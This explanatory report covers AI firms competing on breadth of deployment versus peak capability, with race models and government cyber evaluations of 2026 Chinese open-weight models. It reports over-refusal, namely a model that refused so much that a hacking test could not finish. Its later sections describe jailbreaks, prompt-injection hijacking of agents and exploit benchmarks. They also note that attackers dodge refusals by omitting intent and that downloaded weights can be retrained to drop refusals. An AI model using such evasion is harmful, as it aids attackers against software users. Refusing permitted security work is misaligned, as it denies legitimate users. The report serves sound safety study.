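# Safety pressures when AI developers compete on breadth of deployment rather than peak capability

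## Two ways to compete in AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that back them, compete on both frontier capability and deployment breadth. Frontier capability, the better-known of the two, is the peak ability of the strongest AI models in existence, released or not. A company that leads on it has a model that proves harder theorems or writes better software than any rival's. Deployment breadth is how widely AI is used, counted in users, organisations, countries, devices and machines. A company can lead on breadth with a model that scores lower in tests than several rivals' models, as long as it is good enough for the job, cheap, and easy to build into a phone, a hospital's record system or a car. A breadth race is a competition for wide use.

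When developers compete on peak capability, the main safety concern is what a new and stronger system might do. Competition on breadth shifts the concern to very large numbers of ordinary systems, many of them running where their developer cannot observe them.

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

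The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. Every user request passes through those servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, patch a flaw for all users at once, suspend an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as examples. Munga reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also publish their code and information about the training data, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2.

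In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), MIT technology policy researcher R. David Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open model to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates the openness of most open-weight models. Their users can copy and modify the model, but the training data and methods used to make it often stay private. Edelman also warned that many models marketed as open are only partly so.

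A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. It can delete the original file from a website, but copies that other people have made will keep working on machines it does not control. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. A licence may forbid some uses, which gives the developer grounds to sue but no way to disable the copies. Release also weakens safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Account monitoring and any filters on the developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

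One model can reach people both through its developer's app and through copies that others run. DeepSeek can filter the answers its own app gives, but not those from a private copy that a hospital runs.

### China's dated targets

China's government has made broad deployment of AI a policy, with deadlines. On 26 August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus for short. The council wants to integrate AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is a fully "smart society", with no numerical target.

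The State Council set these percentages without saying how to measure penetration. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, wearables, connected cars and robots, so China could pass 70% largely through sales of new phones, even if few factories or clinics had changed how they work. The targets are good evidence of what officials want, but not of how far adoption has gone.

They also give officials a reason to hurry. In the same document, the State Council tells agencies to refine "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" arrangements for AI applications, which suggests some willingness to accept mistakes. But it also asks that AI enter government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion", and one section covers preventing risks from models whose workings people cannot inspect. In a separate section on open models, the State Council encourages universities to give students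 course credit for open-source contributions.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic blueprint for 2026 to 2030, continues AI Plus. The legislature passed it in March 2026 with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan's priority industries include robotics and intelligent connected vehicles, and iChongqing, a regional news site, reports that the plan also names embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body) as an industry for the future. Writing for the German research institute MERICS before the plan was adopted, Arcesati described a big bet on robots and humanoids and warned that an all-in embrace of AI is "no guarantee of success".

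### Why Chinese firms release weights

Egypt Independent reported that constraints on chips and capital had helped push Chinese firms towards open release. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said in the Brookings podcast that the controls limit Chinese laboratories' computing power and make it harder for them to train the largest models. A laboratory short of chips also struggles to serve millions of users from its own data centres, but if it publishes its weights, other people can supply the hardware.

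The two approaches also differ in price. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, points out that a model anyone can download is hard to charge for, so its maker has to keep costs down from the start. Chinese developers have done this partly through designs such as "mixture of experts", in which only the relevant part of the model runs for each input. Osaji puts the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $11.25. Edelman said that some American companies privately admit they are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them because they cost about 5% as much.

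Open release also helps developers reach customers abroad. A foreign company that depends on an American firm's servers can lose access if Washington or the firm cuts it off, and Edelman heard much anxiety about this from Europeans. A downloaded model carries no such risk, though European buyers also have security worries about Chinese technology. Alibaba's business plan appears to be wide reuse. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes the company's open releases as "an ecosystem and infrastructure strategy", with Qwen as a component that others build into their own products. Its rivals Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept their models mostly closed, followed with open releases in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

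These motives affect safety differently. A firm that releases its models openly because it is short of chips may close them again if it gets more, but more chips would change little for a firm whose aim is to reach more users.

### What the usage figures measure

Most evidence on the spread of open models comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. They also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Hugging Face (2026) published its own figures in a spring report, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives later figures from the same platform in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

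| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models 1.15 billion, US 723 million, European 163 million | Cumulative downloads of the tracked language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Chinese models 41% | Share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, as of spring 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Qwen 2.045 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, as of August | CCPIT |
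| Chinese models 70% | Share of new derivatives (altered versions that others upload), February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Chinese models 72.7% | Share of tokens among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so automated software tests that fetch the same model every night add to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. Models with under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and much of Qwen's lead comes from them. Lambert and Brand also compared models with others of similar size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their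 class, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its own. They nonetheless found that the available measures all favour China, and it would be odd if every one of them were misleading in the same direction.

Totals from companies and the press need more care. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, but CCPIT gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. Alibaba told Fortune that developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of its models. Hugging Face's autumn report put the number at just over 170,000, according to the Chinese news account *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026).

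The OpenRouter share covers only open models. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai university SUFE, estimates that Chinese models handle about a third of all tokens on the service, or roughly one trillion of three trillion a day. OpenRouter is also small compared with Google's Gemini, which processed about 14 trillion tokens a day for outside developers in late 2025. Chinese models clearly lead among open models, but these figures do not show that they lead in AI use as a whole.

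### Neither contest belongs to one country

European developers led in open models first, followed by American and then Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand show that the French company Mistral dominated early downloads and that Meta's Llama took over in 2024. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI all publish weights today. Users also switch readily between models. Munga describes a Ugandan developer who built Sunflower, a multilingual language model, on Qwen, then chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because it needs less computing power and fits on phones.

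American leaders also talk about breadth. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that the country had to win both an innovation race and a diffusion race, and the White House's AI Action Plan calls for exporting the whole American "technology stack" to partners. Fortune (2025) reported that China had gone further in industrial uses of AI. But Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, Amazon uses many robots in its warehouses, and European manufacturers have sold factory robots for decades.

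Chinese laboratories care about test scores. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a web-design comparison at less than a tenth of the listed price. It also reports that leading open models trail comparable closed ones by two to five months on one combined ranking. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, appears to care about the frontier too. He has said that the gap with American models "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent.

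### Whether "two different races" is accurate

Chan has made the fullest case for a real difference. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do essentially any mental task a person can). On a podcast, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced the technology matters and is mostly interested in putting it into factories, schools and hospitals. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, similarly describes China's AI Plus initiative as stopping short of a pursuit of AGI.

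Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, sees less of a choice between the two and argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. The Five-Year Plan supports her view, since it includes work on paths towards general AI alongside its adoption programmes, and AI Plus itself has the goal of breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but he thinks it is seldom their overriding aim. His claim is stronger as an account of the government's priorities than of what the laboratories would do with unlimited chips.

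Others object to the word "race". Chan himself said it "flattens everything". Edelman thinks the idea is more deeply built into policy in China, and that in the United States it often serves to justify decisions after the fact. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes executives at Palantir and Scale AI urging Washington to outpace China while their companies won large defence contracts. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, argue that the preoccupation with who is winning keeps people from asking basic questions. These are good reasons to distrust claims that a country must drop a safety rule or lose. But AI developers are still commercial rivals, as is clear from price cuts and from Baidu's and Moonshot's turn to open release.

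The "two races" therefore differ more by goal than by country. Google competes on peak capability with Gemini and on broad deployment with Gemma, while Zhipu releases model weights for free and also measures itself against the best American models. Safety pressures have to be traced product by product, because a company's nationality is a poor guide to the goal of a given release.

According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Chan's essay *China is running multiple AI races* divides the Chinese effort further, into contests over efficiency, adoption and physical integration. For safety, it is more useful to divide by who controls the system after release, which gives three forms of broad deployment. The first is open models, where control passes to whoever downloads the weights. The second is fast adoption by organisations, where a hospital or government office puts a model to work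 and becomes responsible for how staff use it. The third is physical machines, such as cars and robots, where the manufacturer usually keeps a connection for software updates, but a mistake can injure someone before an update arrives.

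## How competition can weaken or strengthen safety

Testing takes time, and a company competing on breadth of deployment loses customers when it is slow. A company that delays a release for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To keep up, it may cut corners by skipping, shortening or weakening a safety step. Competition can also strengthen safety, since a carmaker whose cars crash less may sell more of them. Economists have mostly modelled races for a single enormous prize, and their results need some adjustment before they apply to phones, hospitals and cars.

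### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its own safety level, s, and otherwise ends in disaster.

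In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 have chosen the same s, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s, so the gain is 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain equals the loss at s = 0.5, so both teams take half precautions and disaster has a 50% chance. Each team's expected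 payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and expect 0.5, but either could then gain by cutting its own safety a little.

For n teams in the same state of ignorance, the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

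| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does more information about teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a closer race is more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to try to win. Risk always falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to recklessness, increases. If μ is large enough and capabilities are private, adding teams instead makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

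### From one prize to shares of a market

Most markets have room for more than one company. The 2013 model can represent this because a losing team keeps 1 − e, so e can also measure how much a company loses by coming second. At e = 1 the winner takes everything, and at e = 0.5 the loser keeps half. The lower half of the table can therefore be read as a shared market. When companies know nothing about their capabilities, sharing the market removes the danger altogether if there are two of them and lowers the risk from 80% to 60% if there are five.

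Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varied more finely how much the prize depends on arriving early. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI systems more capable, and a setting called contest sensitivity determines how much arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning. The prize is a lottery when the setting is zero, while the first to arrive almost always wins when it is very high. At Gan's intermediate baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

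The baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Halving the contest sensitivity lowers the chance to 49%, doubling it raises the chance to 81%, and a pure lottery gives 12%. A common rule on research spending would reduce it to 6%, because a laboratory acting alone considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged across two methods of calculation. That share falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25%. These percentages illustrate the direction of the effects and are not forecasts.

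The important factor in Gan's model is how much a company gains by being early, and that gain can be large even in a market where many companies survive. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can either release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases earlier gets the larger market share. The paper gives several reasons for this advantage: users' data improve the product, good internal models speed up development of the next version, and customers find it costly to switch.

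Choi and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for cases where firms release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This becomes more likely as the advantage of releasing early grows and as the two firms' technologies become more similar. Similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, and an early release is most profitable when both products turn out to be safe, because the early firm then keeps customers its rival would otherwise have won. Developers who build competing products on the same few open models, such as Qwen, are in roughly this position. When tests are unreliable, the opposite problem can arise, with each firm delaying its release to let the other discover the faults.

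A market also changes who suffers from a failure. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, a disaster ruins every competitor, whereas a faulty car mainly hurts its passengers, people nearby and its maker, and may help other carmakers. The careless company therefore bears more of the damage, but its rivals have less reason to want everyone to slow down.

### When rivals can respond to each other

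In several 2026 models, companies adjust as they watch one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the stronger firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate, in the model's units, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above 1, they can sustain a safe pace but not a permanent race. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Small shared risks lead to racing because neither firm has enough to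 lose. Most failures in a breadth race do not threaten a whole industry, so fear of a shared disaster is unlikely to make rivals restrain themselves there.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that information about rivals is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only adds temptation. Firms that choose repeatedly can slow down, let rivals see it, and have them slow down in return. Companies that update their products every few weeks are closer to this repeated case.

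Even then, visibility does not always help. A companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm doubts whether its rival is rational. With little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, quicker news of a rival's decision can make matters worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

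*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more firms, it puts a larger share of its total resources into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained why in an account from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe. That reasoning does not carry over well to ordinary products, because a company that declines to sell a hospital chatbot does not suffer from its competitor's mistakes.

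The models also differ on how much one careful company can achieve. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable commitment to go slower should lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The resulting reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories.

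Gan's result on openness is directly relevant to open models. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real releases fall well short of that because they come with a delay and developers keep some research private, often including their training methods.

All of this is theory, and experiments are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

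Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data afterwards, they found that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The response to the opponent held up in every version of the analysis. The effect of being behind, which gave the study its title, was significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Players in a short game are also a poor stand-in for companies with lawyers, regulators and reputations. Still, the result suggests looking at what a rival did just before a company took a risk.

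### One large risk and ten million small ones

The size and spread of possible accidents affect how quickly anyone notices a cut in testing. In a hypothetical example, one powerful system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a modest product has ten million installations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10,000 loss. Both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, but the powerful system causes no loss in almost every year, while the modest product causes about 1,000 accidents annually.

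Now suppose that both developers halve their testing and that this doubles every chance of failure. Expected losses rise to $20 million for each. Accidents with the modest product rise from about 19 a week to 38, an increase that anyone counting them would notice within a month or two. For the powerful system, the chance of a decade without an accident falls only from 99% to 98%, so its developer could easily conclude that the extra tests had been a waste of money.

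This advantage of the modest product depends on its copies failing separately. A shared fault is a defect in many copies that can make them fail together, as when a whole fleet of robotaxis stops at once. Suppose a tenth of each installation's risk comes from such a fault, and all ten million installations fail when it occurs.

| Invented case | Accidents in a typical year | Largest single event | Expected yearly loss |
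|---|---|---|---|
| One powerful system, full testing | None | $10 billion, 1 in 1,000 chance a year | $10 million |
| One powerful system, half testing | None | $10 billion, 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| Ten million separate copies, full testing | 1,000 | $10,000, many times a year | $10 million |
| Ten million separate copies, half testing | 2,000 | $10,000, many times a year | $20 million |
| Ten million copies with a shared fault, full testing | 900 | $100 billion, 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
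| Ten million copies with a shared fault, half testing | 1,800 | $100 billion, 1 in 50,000 | $20 million |

The expected loss is the same with and without the shared fault, and the yearly accident count looks slightly better with it. But with the fault, the worst event is ten times as large as anything the powerful system could cause, and it can't be predicted from the everyday record. An attacker who found the fault could also trigger it on purpose, which would make the small annual probability a poor guide to the risk. If the model were open-weight, its developer could not repair all the copies itself.

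### When competition makes products safer

Competition can raise safety if careless companies lose business after accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several firms build it into competing products. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, and each mistake damages the agency's reputation. Safety work reduces this damage, which lets an agency sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they set their budgets together to maximise joint profit.

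Tsoy's result covers routine errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. The model's supplier may also spend too little on safety, because it recovers only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates. An open-weight developer that charges no access fees recovers none of the benefit unless safer models bring it hosting customers or other business.

For this mechanism to work, someone has to see the failures and trace them to a product. Crashes and stalled cars are hard to hide. Slightly worse medical advice, spread over thousands of clinics, may never show up as a pattern, because each clinic sees only a few cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Failures are also harder for developers to see when users download their models, because users don't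 have to report anything back.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused by one's product or conduct, can make a company care about damage that its customers would overlook. A company may also accept the cost voluntarily, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has by promising to pay for certain accidents. But no company can pay more than it has. In the invented example, a developer with $2 billion in assets would count a $10 billion disaster as a $2 billion loss, so its expected cost would be $2 million a year instead of $10 million. A developer of the same size whose product caused a thousand small accidents a year would pay the full $10 million.

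*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from the legal and economic literature, finding that markets and liability together control product accidents and small risks much better than catastrophes. Trout has an interest in this conclusion because he works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance against the largest ones, but the point about limited assets is standard economics.

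Making a company pay for all the harm it causes is not always ideal. Choi and colleagues showed that, for a firm without rivals, the most profitable time to release a product is also the best time for the public when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to profit. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. A higher share would delay useful products, because the firm would bear all the costs but collect only some of the benefits. Courts would also have to decide who pays. If a hospital's software supplier alters an open model and a patient is harmed, the original developer, the supplier or the hospital may be at fault.

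For competition to improve safety, buyers must also be able to judge how safe a product is. Anyone can compare prices, but few customers can test how often a model gives dangerous advice or how a self-driving car behaves in rare traffic conditions. If they cannot tell which product is safer, they will not pay extra for safety and will buy the cheaper one. Independent tests, certificates and insurance premiums that reflect risk can help, but they do less for people who never chose the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a car.

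Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. They also ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks, giving it an average 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. That figure is a summary of opinion, and it covers competition in both developing and deploying AI, so we can't use it to determine which of the two the experts feared more.

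### Time to learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI's effects on society, take a more hopeful view of broad deployment in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects arrive gradually because people and institutions change more slowly than models improve. Early users run into problems while the stakes are still limited, which gives regulators, insurers and professions time to respond. Society can also build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from failures that nobody prevented. The thousand small accidents in the invented example fit this argument well, since engineers can learn from each one before the next million copies go out.

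Some economic models support adopting risky technologies gradually. Choi and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which society does best by adopting such a technology slowly at first and faster as its risks become clear. They also cite Gans, who found that the case for delaying adoption depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can reverse it.

Those two conditions are also where the hopeful argument is weakest. Choi and colleagues assume in their model that one period of use reveals whether a product is safe and that firms can then withdraw it. A developer can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers but cannot withdraw published weights. Use also does not reveal a shared fault that has never been triggered, or a slow loss of skill among doctors who rely on software. In such cases, wide adoption adds to the eventual damage without adding much knowledge.

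Speed also matters because the argument relies on gradual adoption, and a breadth race rewards whoever makes adoption faster. The deadlines on China's targets add to the pressure, although sales of new phones could meet much of those targets and leave hospitals and factories more time. A government office that installs a chatbot to meet a deadline has less time.

### A test for corner-cutting

To separate corner-cutting from other failures, it helps to ask whether a safety step was missing, whether competition caused the omission, and whether harm followed. These questions apply equally to language models, cars and robots. A missing safety test or an accident does not by itself prove that a company cut corners.

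Deciding whether a company skipped a safety step requires a standard of comparison, such as a legal requirement, the company's own earlier practice or promise, or what similar companies normally do. If nobody has yet worked out how to test a new kind of machine, a company that sells it may be reckless, but it has not skipped an established step. A company can also have a step in place that achieves nothing. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and describes reviews that lose their influence because the schedule is too short or the reviewers can only advise. The paper relies on public documents, which are weak evidence of what happened inside the companies. Its distinction between having a review and having one with influence is still useful, and a review that comes too late to change a release should count as missing.

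Competition is the hardest of the three to establish. A developer may omit a test because it lacks money or staff, considers the risk small, or isn't legally required to run it. The best evidence is a record of the decision, such as an internal message that mentions a rival's launch or a policy that allows weaker safeguards if competitors have them. A change of practice soon after a rival's release suggests competitive pressure and matches what Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their players, but companies also release products close together for ordinary reasons. Asking whether the company would have taken the same step without rivals can help.

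A company that skipped a safety step because of competition cut a corner, whether or not anyone was harmed. Any harm that followed can be attributed to that decision if the step would probably have prevented it. A lack of reported accidents is good evidence that a product is safe when its failures would be frequent and visible, but poor evidence that it is free of shared faults or the risk of a rare disaster. Often nobody counts accidents involving downloaded models, so their safety may have to be recorded as unknown.

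## Four Chinese open-weight releases in 2026

Between June and October 2026, two Beijing companies released four open-weight models, each among the strongest that people could download at the time. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, made GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot made Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the safety debate about them concerns hacking. A model that writes good software can often find flaws in other people's software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a system or make it misbehave.

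Most of these were staged releases, in which the developer first offers the model through its own servers, or only to chosen partners, and publishes the weights later. Until the weights are published, the developer can still repair or withdraw the model, and software makers have some time to fix the flaws found with it.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Gap | Outside tests before the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
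| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | About a week at most | None known |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | By 27 July | Up to 11 days | British and American government institutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Chinese universities and security firms, with Zhipu |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Promised by 4 November | Up to 12 days | None known |

A gap benefits the developer commercially, because nobody else can sell access to the model during those days, so it is not in itself a sign of caution.

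### GLM-5.2 came without safety results

Zhipu posted the weights of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face the day it announced the model's launch, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) mentions an announcement about a week earlier that came without weights. The model is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, finished its own evaluation on 8 July, about three weeks after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Zhipu had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Zhipu also published no safety framework, a document setting out the dangers a developer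 tests for and how it will respond to them. Zhipu may have run tests and kept the results private, but users and governments could not check them.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. One of its main tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users.

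For these comparisons, CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off. These are the filters and monitors that a developer places around a model. The refusals trained into the models themselves stayed on for every model. The scores therefore measure what each model can do rather than how much help the public could get from it. The public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have those filters on, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 has none unless its user adds them.

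CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models set up as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It also resisted instructions that attackers hide in emails or documents to hijack an AI agent. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, and tailored attacks took longer to work on it than on other open-weight models.

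According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 turns down requests that sound malicious but accepts technical work that doesn't, which may explain why CAISI saw some refusals and SaferAI saw none. An attacker can therefore avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for asking. But security staff also write exploits, to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, and a model that refuses all such work is of little use to them. People who run downloaded weights can also remove a model's safeguards, so the model may be easier to misuse than its refusal rate suggests.

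In June, GLM-5.2 was still weak at long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security-testing company Irregular, found that the model did best on short technical tasks and completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often got through an early stage but failed to build on it.

Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, a step it had not taken with GLM-5.2 two months earlier. There is little evidence that competition explains the difference. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after Washington limited the use of Anthropic's two strongest models to US citizens, which was a good moment to win foreign customers. Zhipu might have brought the date forward, but it can't have prepared the release in a day. It may also have seen no need to wait, since GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed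 models.

### Kimi K3 and the early government test

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together in the interim and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) again compares the model with American models whose system-level safeguards were off.

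On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

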